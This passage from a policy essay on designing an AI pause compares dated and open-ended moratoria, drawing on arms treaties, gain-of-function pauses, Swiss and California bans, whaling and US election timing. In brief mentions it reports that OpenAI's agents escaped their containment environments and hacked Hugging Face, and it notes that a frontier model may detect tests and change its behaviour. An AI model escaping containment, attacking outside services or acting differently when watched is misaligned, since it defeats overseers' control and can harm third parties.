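| **Iran deal** | Separate dates, mostly 8 to 25 years | US left in 2018, UN sanctions returned in 2025 |
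| **ABM Treaty** | Unlimited, 6 months' notice | US left after 30 years |
| **INF Treaty** | Unlimited, 6 months' notice | US left after 31 years |
| **1958 test moratorium** | One year | Lasted almost 3 years |
| **1992 US test moratorium** | 9 months | Presidents continued it for decades |
| **Test-ban treaty** | Unlimited once in force | Never came into force |

Agreements with time limits have sometimes lasted much longer than planned. In the mid-1990s, the most powerful government involved in the NPT and the 1992 moratorium wanted both to continue, and both were easy to renew. A majority could extend the NPT, and a president could prolong the moratorium alone. New START's first renewal was similarly easy, but its second would have needed either a new treaty or an informal deal between two hostile governments.

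In the earlier two-state example, removing an end date seemed to help only if leaving was harder than declining to renew. New START and the ABM Treaty fit this pattern. Washington let New START lapse by not answering an offer, while for almost three decades no president was willing to give formal notice of leaving the ABM Treaty. But missile defences worked badly for most of that time, so American governments also had less reason to leave.

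The most consistent finding is that states prepared for limits to end while the limits were still in force. They did so before an expiry date, during a notice period and under an informal moratorium with no end date. A fixed date makes the preparation open and predictable, which gives the other side a better chance to keep pace. The Soviet nuclear tests of 1961, which broke the informal moratorium, surprised the other side more than the battleships Britain began building in 1937, after treaty limits expired.

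These cases can't settle which design lasts longer. The NPT began with an end date and is still in force after 56 years, although the other treaties with end dates seem to have done clearly worse than the open-ended ABM and INF treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no end date, and no country has withdrawn. But the Soviet Union violated it with a large secret weapons programme, so a treaty's survival is a poor measure of whether it works.

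The cases are also not independent. The United States was involved in every case in the table, and Trump was president when it left the Iran deal and the INF Treaty and when New START expired. Three endings under one president are weaker evidence about duration clauses than three under different governments would be.

Governments also decide whether to set an end date based on their situation. If they set dates when they trust each other least, as Koremenos's theory of uncertainty suggests they might, then treaties with end dates could end sooner even if the dates did no harm. And some agreements might never have been reached without a time limit. Several European governments resisted a permanent NPT in the 1960s, and nobody can know how many would have stayed out if the superpowers had insisted on one.

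## What moratoria on research and technology have shown

Moratoria on research and technology resemble an AI pause more than most arms treaties do, because they stop people from developing or using something instead of limiting the number of weapons. Of the seven moratoria below, two began with a fixed end date, four with a condition for lifting them, and one with only a review date. Three concern gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus or another microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily.

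| Moratorium | Design | Planned length | Actual length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA, 1974** | Conditional | None set | 7 months in full, 23 months until federal rules | Scientists agreed on precautions, then the US government issued guidelines |
| **Bird flu transmission, 2012** | Fixed term, later conditional | 60 days | 1 year | The researchers declared its aims met in some countries |
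| **US gain-of-function funding, 2014** | Conditional, with a target | Under 1 year | 3 years 2 months | A new review policy |
| **US gain-of-function funding, 2025** | Conditional, with a target | 120 days | Over 18 months so far | In force in mid-November 2026 |
| **Swiss genetically modified crops, 2005** | Fixed term | 5 years | 21 years so far | In force until at least the end of 2030 |
| **New nuclear plants in California, 1976** | Conditional | None set | 50 years so far | Still in force |
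| **Commercial whaling, agreed in 1982** | Review clause | Reassessment by 1990 | About 40 years so far | Still in force |

All four moratoria with a planned length ran longer than planned. The bird flu pause lasted about six times as long as announced, and the 2014 funding pause lasted more than three times its target length. The 2025 suspension had lasted almost five times its target length by mid-November 2026, and the Swiss ban will have lasted five times its original term by the end of 2030. A six-month AI pause extended by the same factors would last between 19 months and about three years.

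That range is a poor basis for forecasting how an AI pause would go, because people remember controversial moratoria better than ones that ended on schedule, and none of these four cost an industry nearly as much as an AI pause would.

### Sixty days of bird flu

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread between ferrets through the air. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, so the results caused alarm. On 20 January 2012 the two men and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that would make the virus more transmissible in mammals, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). Fouchier said they worried a government might stop the work, as CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reported.

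In mid-February, four weeks into the pause, participants at a World Health Organization meeting recommended continuing it until the relevant authorities had fully clarified the safety and security conditions for the research. The researchers agreed, which turned a fixed-term pause into a conditional halt.

By October the leaders of the pause wanted it to end. *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012) argued that some countries had now met the conditions and that waiting for every country to decide was unreasonable. A Dutch advisory commission had confirmed that the precautions in the Rotterdam laboratory's original permit were still adequate. Canada's public health agency had decided that H5N1 viruses able to spread efficiently between people needed the highest level of containment, a stricter requirement than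 the Dutch one. Both decisions counted towards ending the pause, because the condition required a ruling from the authorities and did not specify how safe the laboratories had to be.

The researchers declared the pause over in January 2013. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues again said that its aims had been met "in some countries". They said scientists elsewhere, including those with American funding, should wait for their own governments.

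The flu researchers who had stopped their work judged for themselves whether they could restart it, as OpenAI did in 2026, and they settled for deciding country by country. That did little harm, because a Dutch laboratory that restarted first could gain only a few months on an American one. But if American AI companies restarted because the United States had finished its rules, Chinese companies would be unlikely to wait for China to finish its own.

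### Five years of Swiss farming

In November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops. The ban was due to expire on 27 November 2010, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Extension of moratorium “For GMO-free agriculture”* (2008). Parliament has extended it five times, most recently in June 2025, until the end of 2030, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*. The ban has always allowed field trials and the sale of modified crops as food or animal feed.

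Supporters of the ban had to get a new law passed for each extension, which proved easy. All the cantons backed the first extension, as did the farmers', consumer and environmental organisations, while researchers and some business groups opposed it, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture*. In 2025 the lower house voted 153 to 42 for the latest extension, as Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* reported, and nobody in the upper house voted against it. Farmers' organisations supported the ban even though it binds farmers, whereas AI companies would fight an extension of a pause on their own work.

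The extensions were supposed to give the government time to write rules to follow the ban. At the first extension, the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, said that the conditions for growing modified crops had to be settled by November 2013. Parliament later asked for a proposal on newer breeding techniques by mid-2024, according to the ETH Board's *Gene Technology Act*. In 2025 that work was still too far behind to avoid a legal vacuum when the ban expired, Swissinfo reported. A parliamentary committee wanted to extend the ban by two years, but the government persuaded it to choose five. An end date is meant to force a decision, but legislators could postpone this one with a vote that few of them opposed.

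Missing rules were only part of the reason. A national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no special danger to health or the environment from genetically modified plants, but Parliament still extended the ban. According to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*, the government has said it would draft a legal framework for growing the crops if consumers accepted them more and farmers showed real interest. In practice, the ban continues until public opinion changes, even though the law sets an end date.

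This is the clearest case here of what Barnett feared, a temporary ban that people keep extending. It happened without the sudden jump in capabilities that he thought would make people afraid to resume.

### Precautions that scientists could build

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. Scientists were to wait until either somebody had evaluated the hazards better or there were adequate ways to stop the organisms from spreading.

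About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced most of the moratorium with a rule that riskier-seeming experiments needed stronger containment. Containment included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued formal guidelines in June 1976. This is probably why Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, dates the moratorium from 1974 to 1976, while others end it with the conference.

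Researchers had to contain recombinant DNA but did not have to prove it harmless. They could meet that condition themselves by equipping laboratories and breeding weaker bacteria. Because the rules were graded by risk, researchers could also begin with the safer experiments and learn from those. The feared accidents did not happen, and NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years on the basis of evidence that a total halt would not have produced.

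The guidelines far outlasted the moratorium. They were nearly 50 years old in August 2026, when NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them.

AI has only a partial equivalent of weakened bacteria. Scientists could test whether a strain survived outside the laboratory, and the bacteria could not recognise the test and change their behaviour. A frontier model may be able to do both, and OpenAI's agents broke out of the environments meant to contain them.

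### Waiting for a policy

On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments that would probably make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air between mammals. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy on such research. Officials allowed six months for an advisory board to draft recommendations and for a scientific conference to discuss them, then three months to write the policy. The head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security.

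The process took more than three years. Officials published general guidance in January 2017, and the health department took another 11 months to turn it into a procedure for reviewing risky projects. NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, the day the procedure came out, in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

The government controlled both the pause and the condition for ending it, and it lost little by being slow. The researchers lost their funding but could not write the policy themselves. If an AI halt lasted until a new regulator was set up, companies would also depend on officials who might be in no hurry, though the companies could lobby far harder than virologists.

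The new policy didn't settle the argument either. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, "at least until the completion of the policy" that would replace the existing one, according to the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). The order gave his science office 120 days to write the new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The office missed the 2 September 2025 deadline and did not answer when Reason (2025) asked for comment.

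The policy appeared on 20 July 2026, almost 11 months late, but the suspension continued. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension stays in force until funding agencies have issued guidance and set up an independent review body. The 2025 order allowed officials to add these conditions because it required the suspension to last "at least" until the policy was complete.

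Even the new timetable is uncertain. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH gives agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to publish guidance, so the last deadline would be 17 November 2026. But the policy itself mentions both 120 and 180 days for guidance, and the longer period ends in mid-January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for researchers with entries up to 16 November, still described the research as paused.

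Researchers will face more restrictions after the suspension ends than they did before it began. The policy permanently bars federal money for work that meets its definition of dangerous, and work that might meet the definition will need a review to confirm that it doesn't. Officials must review the whole policy at least every four years, but the ban stays unless they change it. A scientist waiting for the suspension to lift could therefore find that their project falls under a ban with no condition for ending it.

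Since January 2012, American scientists who rely on federal grants have spent more than a third of the time under some kind of pause on making bird flu more transmissible. The conditions for ending the first two pauses were met, but each time officials later stopped the work again. The pauses never applied to researchers with enough private money to work without federal grants. According to the 2026 policy, Congress would have to pass a law to stop those researchers. An AI halt would need such a law from the start because frontier AI companies don't depend on research grants.

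### Waiting for a waste dump

In 1976 California barred new nuclear power plants until there was a way to dispose of their waste. The ban exempted plants already planned or running at two sites. The Independent Institute's *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026), which opposes the ban, traces it to an amendment to the 1974 law that created the state's energy commission.

The text is more precise than most proposals for ending an AI halt. According to LegalFix's *Section 25524.2*, the commission must find that a demonstrated technology exists for disposing of high-level nuclear waste and that the federal government has approved it. The commission then reports to the legislature, and either chamber can reject the finding within 100 legislative days. If neither does, the commission may license new plants. A companion provision covers plants for reprocessing used fuel.

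Fifty years later, the conditions have not been met. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2012-016* (2013) examined a proposal to extend them to existing reactors and concluded that all of those reactors would have to shut down immediately. The federal government chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as its waste site in 1987 but stopped funding the project around 2010. The country still has no permanent site (Nuclear Energy Institute, *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*).

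An electricity company cannot meet California's condition for new reactors on its own, because only the federal government can approve the waste technology. The federal government has little to gain in Nevada from letting California build reactors. Finland has built a deep repository for its own waste, but California's law would still require American approval.

People who want new reactors have therefore tried to change the law instead of meeting its condition. A bill reported in the American Nuclear Society's *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* would have exempted advanced reactors. Opponents welcomed the defeat of one such attempt, AB 2647, in Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium*. Wisconsin and Kentucky changed their laws without waiting for a waste site. Wisconsin repealed its ban in 2016, and in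 2017 Kentucky replaced its requirement for permanent disposal with a requirement for a storage plan.

The ban may have lasted partly because so few companies wanted to break it. Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate an agreement to close one of the state's nuclear plants, said that no Californian utility or independent power producer had shown "the slightest interest" in building more at such a cost, according to Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026). The ban's duration is therefore poor evidence that an equally strict condition would hold back AI companies, which are eager to train their next models.

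### Whales and a three-quarters majority

In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The decision required the Commission to assess the ban's effects on whale populations by 1990 and to consider setting new limits. The decision had no provision for the ban to lapse if members disagreed, and changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes.

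By the early 1990s, the commission's scientists had designed a cautious method for calculating catch limits. The chair of its scientific committee resigned in 1993 because the commission's members would not adopt it. The members accepted the method in principle a year later but never used it, because they couldn't agree on inspections and many had come to oppose commercial whaling regardless of how many whales there were. Japan's 2018 proposal to resume some hunts needed 75% of the votes but received 40%, losing 27 to 41.

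Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Norway had formally objected to the commission's 1982 moratorium, so the ban never bound it. A review clause with a high threshold for change can keep a ban in force for decades, but it also gives a determined minority few options besides leaving. The remaining whaling members could tolerate a departure, but if a single leading country left an AI halt, the halt could end for everyone.

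### Procedures and states of the world

A condition is procedural if somebody can meet it by completing a named act, such as adopting a policy, issuing guidance or holding a vote. It is substantive if it depends on a state of the world, such as whether people can dispose of nuclear waste safely. A procedural condition need not include a substantive test, but a substantive condition still needs a procedure, because somebody has to decide whether it has been met.

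| Moratorium | What had to happen | Kind of condition | Could those it bound do this? | Who judged? | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA** | Better knowledge of hazards, or adequate containment | Substantive | Yes | Scientists, then NIH | Yes |
| **Bird flu, after February 2012** | Authorities settle the safety conditions | Procedural | No | The researchers | In some countries |
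| **2014 funding pause** | Government adopts a policy | Procedural | No | The government | Yes, over two years late |
| **2025 suspension** | Government completes a policy, then guidance and a review body | Procedural | No | The government | Policy only, by mid-November 2026 |
| **California nuclear ban** | Somebody demonstrates waste disposal and the federal government approves it | Substantive | No | State commission and legislature | No |

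The procedural conditions have mostly been met, though late. Of the two substantive conditions, scientists met the one they could work on themselves, while the one that depended on the federal government has not been met in half a century. The outcome seems to depend on whether someone able to meet the condition also has a reason to. Scientists in 1974 wanted to get back to their experiments. In 2014 the government said from the start that it wanted to decide which studies should go ahead. In California, the companies had a reason to want the condition met, but meeting it was up to the federal government.

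It also mattered who decided when a halt could end. The flu researchers decided for themselves, so they could resume before every country had made its decision, but outsiders had only their word that they didn't need to wait. Bans lasted longest where lifting them required agreement from several bodies with different interests, as in California, or from a large majority, as in whaling.

Five conditions are too few to prove any of this, and a condition's wording may reflect how long people want a halt to last rather than determine how long it lasts. People who expect to resume will tend to choose a condition that officials can meet within a year, while people who want a ban to last may choose one they think will never be met. If so, rewriting California's condition as a procedure would not have ended the ban, because the ban's supporters would have resisted the change.

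Procedural conditions are easy to meet, which is also their weakness. When the US pause on funding gain-of-function research ended on 19 December 2017, the only new safeguard was that officials would review some projects before funding them. Supporters of an AI halt who think superintelligence could kill everyone would not accept a similar review as a reason to resume training. But if they insist on a purely substantive condition, they should expect companies to spend their effort on getting it repealed.

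### Consensus and consent

The 2025 statement on superintelligence sets two conditions, "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in", and as written both are substantive.

AI companies are in a better position than Californian utilities because they can do some of the work that scientific consensus requires. They can research alignment, publish the results and let outsiders test their safeguards. But they cannot make independent scientists agree, and they would have no one to apply to once they thought the scientists agreed. Governments could fix the second problem by specifying a panel, the question it would vote on and the majority required. The 2014 pause offers a simple model, in which an advisory board drafted recommendations, other scientists criticised them and the government decided without waiting for unanimity.

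If a panel voted on whether there was consensus, the vote could pass while the danger remained. The recombinant DNA case suggests a compromise in which the panel approves specific safeguards instead of declaring the whole technology safe. Developers would build the safeguards, independent experts would try to defeat them, and governments would allow less risky training first. This would work only if evidence from smaller models were informative about larger ones, which many supporters of a halt doubt.

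Public buy-in is easier to turn into a procedure because governments already know how to hold votes. In Maine, a new nuclear plant needs voters' approval in a statewide election, and the state's utilities commission must then certify that its waste plans meet federal standards. Hawaii requires approval by two-thirds of both houses of its legislature. A government could hold a similar vote before lifting an AI halt instead of relying on polls. However, a vote in the United States would not show whether people in India or China accepted the risk.

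The Swiss and whaling cases suggest that consent could be harder to obtain than technical evidence. In both, scientists went a long way towards answering the technical question, but the ban continued because voters' representatives or member governments did not want the activity. Swiss voters chose the ban in 2005 and have never voted on whether to lift it, so nobody can be sure how they would vote. Regular votes on an AI halt would at least put the question to the public, but people would have little reason to vote to lift the halt if they had seen no benefit from the technology because nobody had been allowed to build it.

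## Which design survives a change of government

The 2014 pause on funding dangerous virus experiments had no end date. It began under President Obama and continued for 11 months after Donald Trump took office in January 2017. Its supporters didn't have to persuade the new government to keep it. If the pause had been set to expire in March 2017, they would have had only a few weeks to persuade officials who had just arrived.

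A new government may want to end a pause, or it may just have other priorities. In either case, it won't renew a fixed-term pause, which will lapse on its end date. An open-ended halt survives the change of government unless the new government wants to end it and can pass a repeal.

Suppose the next government has a 40% chance of supporting the pause, a 40% chance of being indifferent and a 20% chance of being hostile, and that it can pass any law it likes. A pause that ends unless renewed then has a 40% chance of surviving, while one that continues unless repealed has an 80% chance, because an indifferent government would neither renew a pause nor repeal one.

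A new government may be indifferent to AI policy. After OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, the writer Jasmine Sun said on the podcast ChinaTalk that people did care about AI safety, but that she didn't expect anyone to vote on AI as a top-five issue. The cost of living and perceived corruption dominated the November 2026 congressional elections, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Politicians who win on such issues have little reason to spend their first months in office renewing an AI law.

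An open-ended halt loses much of its advantage if a single office can end it. An indifferent president might drop the halt as a favour to a company, or in exchange for something unrelated. If indifferent presidents did this half the time, the halt's chance of survival in the example would fall from 80% to 60%. A conditional halt has the same weakness if the president appoints the person who judges the conditions. A new president could end the halt without a vote in Congress by replacing that person with someone who finds that the conditions are met. California's nuclear ban guards against this by letting either chamber of the legislature reject a finding that its conditions are met.

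A president can also leave a law in place and not enforce it. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. On his first day back in office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he repeated the order through the year while he arranged a sale. An AI company might hesitate to rely on such an order to start an illegal training run, because a later president could still prosecute, but the run would take only months and could be finished before that president took office.

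### From a company's promise to a treaty

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause without any change of government. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pausing if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. The policy had no expiry date, but Anthropic's board could change it. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Nine months after the change, it delayed a training run anyway, so the written policy was a poor guide to what the company would do.

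An executive order binds more companies but is about as easy to undo. President Biden's order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to report safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Republican platform promised to repeal it, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. This order also had no end date, but that didn't protect it from a new president who opposed it and could revoke it with only his own signature.

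*How long do policy changes matter*, by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, mentions research showing that presidents rarely revoke executive orders. Even orders with expiry dates can last if one person can easily renew them. An American national emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, and presidents of both parties have kept the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 in force for more than 45 years. An indifferent president will probably sign a routine notice that officials have already drafted, but a new act of Congress is much harder to get.

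A statute without an end date is the hardest of these for a new government to remove, because the House, the Senate and the president must normally all agree to repeal it. In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents have left treaties on their own authority, as they did with the ABM and INF treaties. In 1979, the Supreme Court dismissed a case that members of Congress had brought over President Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan.

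Congress can try to close this gap. In December 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, although no president has yet tested the rule. It could do the same for an AI treaty. It could also write the limits into a domestic statute, which would still bind American companies if a president left the treaty. But China would then be free to resume training, and Congress would face intense pressure to repeal the statute.

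| Instrument | Who can end it | Under an indifferent new government | Under a hostile new government |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company pledge** | The company | Depends on the company | Depends on the company |
| **Executive order, no end date** | The president | Usually stays | Can end in a day |
| **Executive order, yearly notice** | The president | Probably continues | Can end in a day |
| **Statute with an end date** | Anyone who can block renewal | Probably lapses | Lapses, if not repealed sooner |
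| **Statute, no end date** | House, Senate and president together | Stays, perhaps unenforced | Stays unless a repeal passes |
| **Treaty, no end date** | In practice, the president | Usually stays | Ends after the notice period |

Whether a pause is imposed by executive order or by statute can matter more than whether it ends on a set date or when a condition is met. A hostile president could revoke an open-ended order on the first day in office, but would need Congress to repeal a statute with five years left to run.

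### What happens to laws after elections

Elections shorten the lives of federal programmes. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed the 2,059 programmes that the American government set up between 1971 and 2003. They found that programmes were often cut, altered or eliminated, and more often when control of Congress changed parties, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Eliminations spiked in the first year of the Reagan administration. A new majority can hurt a programme by cutting its budget, but a ban on AI training stays in law without funding, although its inspectors need salaries.

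Repealing a law is harder. The political scientist Jordan Ragusa studied landmark laws passed between 1951 and 2006, counting a law as repealed if Congress removed at least one major provision. The politics site Good Authority reported that the risk of repeal rose for about ten years after enactment, peaked at 13% and then declined. The 13% is the risk in a single two-year Congress, according to LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010). Even if a law faced that peak risk in each of its first five Congresses, it would have a 50% chance of reaching its tenth year with every major provision intact, and the actual chance was higher because the risk started lower.

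Ragusa treats a lapsed sunset clause as a separate way of undoing a policy, so the 13% covers only deliberate repeals. It doesn't measure how many laws with end dates lapse because a new government doesn't care about them. Comparing similar laws with and without end dates would settle the question, but none of this research does so.

Ragusa and Nate Birkhead later examined major repeals from 1877 to 2012. They found that repeals became more likely as voters removed the coalition that had passed a law, and less likely when the House and the Senate were far apart politically (LegBranch, *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation*). They also compared kinds of bill over 60 years and found that repeals were less likely to pass either chamber than new laws, amendments, reauthorisations or spending bills (Ragusa, *Undoing Past Policies*).

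A party that controls the House, the Senate and the presidency is only slightly more likely to succeed in repealing laws. The majority's unity matters more, as does whether it has just won Congress after a long time out of power. Republicans had both advantages after 1994 and repealed several landmark laws, including the national speed limit. In 2017 they controlled both chambers and the presidency but failed to repeal Obama's health care law.

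Neither American party will have been out of power for long in January 2029. Democrats last controlled both chambers in the Congress that ended in January 2023, and Republicans will have lost control only in January 2027. Ragusa's evidence therefore suggests that an open-ended pause enacted in 2027 would have a fair chance of surviving even if its opponents won the presidency and both chambers in 2028.

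An AI pause may be less likely to survive. Ragusa argues that laws survive because a few people gain a lot from them while everyone shares the cost. With a pause, everyone shares the benefit while a few companies bear most of the cost. Even when a law has strong beneficiaries, they don't always save it. Ragusa gave the clean-energy subsidies of 2022 a good chance of surviving the Congress elected in 2024, partly because 18 House Republicans had asked their leaders not to repeal the tax credits prematurely. But in July 2025 Congress ended the credits for electric cars and began winding down those for wind and solar power.

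Republicans did that through a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster but is mostly limited to taxes and spending. A repeal of an AI pause would probably not qualify, so it would need 60 votes in the Senate.

Opponents of a pause may not need to repeal it. In 2017 Congress cut the penalty for going without health insurance to zero but left the requirement in the law. A new government could likewise leave an AI pause in force but raise its compute ceiling a thousandfold. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied amendments and found that laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than those made by strong, unified ones. Divided government at enactment was one of the conditions they examined. Any pause Congress passes in 2027 will come from a divided government, which makes later amendment more likely.

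A conditional halt may depend on a new agency as well as a law. *Political Learning from Rare Events*, a study of federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, found that the risk of termination was highest about five years after an agency's creation and lower under divided government. An agency set up in 2027 to judge whether training is safe would be five years old in 2032.

### The American calendar from 2027

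Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027, but Trump can still veto bills. NPR reported that he said "I'll become Mr. Veto" in an interview published the day before the election, but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals". The day after the vote, Democrats and allied independents had 54 Senate seats with two races uncalled, according to The Indian Express's *US midterm election results 2026* (2026). They would need four to six Republicans to reach 60 votes, and 11 to 13 to reach the 67 that can override a veto if every senator votes.

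Trump's position on AI has shifted. In September he rejected calls to slow development. In early November he told *60 Minutes* that he didn't mind controls and would work with Democrats on them, as long as America didn't end up far behind China, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*.

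A pause in early 2027 therefore looks unlikely. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thought significant American legislation would probably have to wait for a major incident. Suppose one happens this winter and a statute halts frontier training on 1 March 2027.

| Length | Expires | Elections before then | New president before then? | Who decides on renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
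| **Six months** | 1 September 2027 | None | No | Trump and the Congress elected in 2026 |
| **Two years** | 1 March 2029 | November 2028 | Yes, January 2029 | A president 40 days into the job and the Congress elected in 2028 |
| **Five years** | 1 March 2032 | November 2028 and November 2030 | Yes, January 2029 | The president elected in 2028 and the Congress elected in 2030 |

The six-month pause would expire before a new government took office, so the people who passed it would decide whether to renew it. The main danger is that their alarm fades over the summer. The pause would also end slightly before 30 September, the deadline for Congress to fund the government. If it ended on that day, supporters could attach a renewal to a funding bill. To keep a six-month pause going until March 2029, they would need three renewals under Trump and then a fourth from his successor.

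Two years is the worst of the three lengths for an indifferent government. The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so a new president is certain. Many senior posts would still be empty 40 days into the term, and the president would want Congress to work on the issues that had won the election. President Biden extended New START within about two weeks of taking office, but he didn't need a vote in Congress.

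Supporters could ask the outgoing Congress and Trump to renew the pause after the 2028 election, before the new Congress meets on 3 January. Or legislators could choose a better expiry date at the start. A 34-month pause would expire on 31 December 2029, giving the new government most of a year to consider renewal. Moving the dates by even a few weeks can change who is in office when the pause expires. If the two-year pause had begun on 10 January 2027 instead of 1 March, Trump would still be president when it expired, and the new Congress would be one week old.

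A five-year pause would give the president three years to form a view, but it would expire eight months before the 2032 presidential election. A hostile government could try to repeal it as early as January 2029. The ten-year hardwired pause would run through three presidential elections and expire in March 2037, again 40 days into a presidential term.

A statute with no end date would be fairly safe until January 2029. If Trump turned against it in the autumn of 2027, he could not get it repealed without the new Democratic majorities in Congress. Under the six-month version, he could end the pause by vetoing the renewal, and Democrats would need the same 11 to 13 Republicans in the Senate to override the veto.

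### Does renewal give a new government a stake?

Supporters of end dates argue that renewal makes a measure more durable because a president who signs a renewal shares responsibility for it. A president who inherits an open-ended halt can treat it as the other party's mistake. Once both parties have voted for a measure, neither gains much by attacking it.

Some research on repeals fits this. Ragusa finds that repeals are mostly partisan and argues that a party will defend its own laws whether or not they work well. If repeal becomes more likely once voters have removed the coalition that passed a law, renewing the law should help it survive, because the current majority then takes that coalition's place. Presidents of both parties signed renewals of the internet tax moratorium, for example.

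Governments renew the measures they already like, so a law that three presidents have renewed will look durable whether or not the renewals made it so. The laws that failed at their first renewal are no longer around for comparison. Patashnik and Zelizer, who study how policies change the politics around them, call a policy's capacity to do so "contingent, conditional, and contested".

Freitas-Groff offers better evidence, and it mostly counts against the argument. He collected more than 800 state policies that American voters had passed or rejected since 1900, all with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Luck largely decides such close votes, so the two groups should be alike in other ways. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed.

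The policies lasted because people stopped thinking about them. He found no sign that they had built up support or changed people's minds. Policies that attracted heavy news coverage before the vote, or that directly affected many people, were less likely to last. A renewal date makes people think about the policy again, just when an open-ended law might have begun to benefit from neglect. An AI pause would probably never be obscure, so it would benefit less from neglect than most state laws do.

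Regular renewal may also keep a law's risk of repeal high. If that risk falls after ten years because people have adapted to the law, it may never fall for a measure that Congress reopens every two years.

If a new government renews a dated pause, both parties are committed to it, but even a strong commitment would take a long time to make up for the risk that the first renewal fails. Suppose an open-ended halt has an 85% chance of surviving each change of government, while a dated pause has a 50% chance of surviving the first change and, if renewed, a 95% chance of surviving each one after that. The dated pause would be more likely than the halt to still be in force only after the sixth change.

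| Changes of government | Open-ended halt still in force | Dated pause still in force |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 85% | 50% |
| **3** | 61% | 45% |
| **5** | 44% | 41% |
| **6** | 38% | 39% |

The dated pause overtakes the conditional halt only at the sixth change of government, which in the United States would take at least two decades. If the chance of the first renewal were 75%, it would do so at the third. The argument for a stake is therefore much stronger for measures that a new government will probably renew anyway. An AI pause is unlikely to be one of them, because its opponents include some of the country's richest companies.

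Legislators could also require both chambers to vote on the halt within the first year of each presidential term, but keep it in force unless the chambers passed a repeal. A new government that voted to keep the halt would commit itself to it and share responsibility for it. Members would probably take this vote less seriously than one needed to keep the halt in force, and some would vote no in protest, knowing that this alone wouldn't end it. But the halt would no longer lapse if an indifferent government forgot about it.
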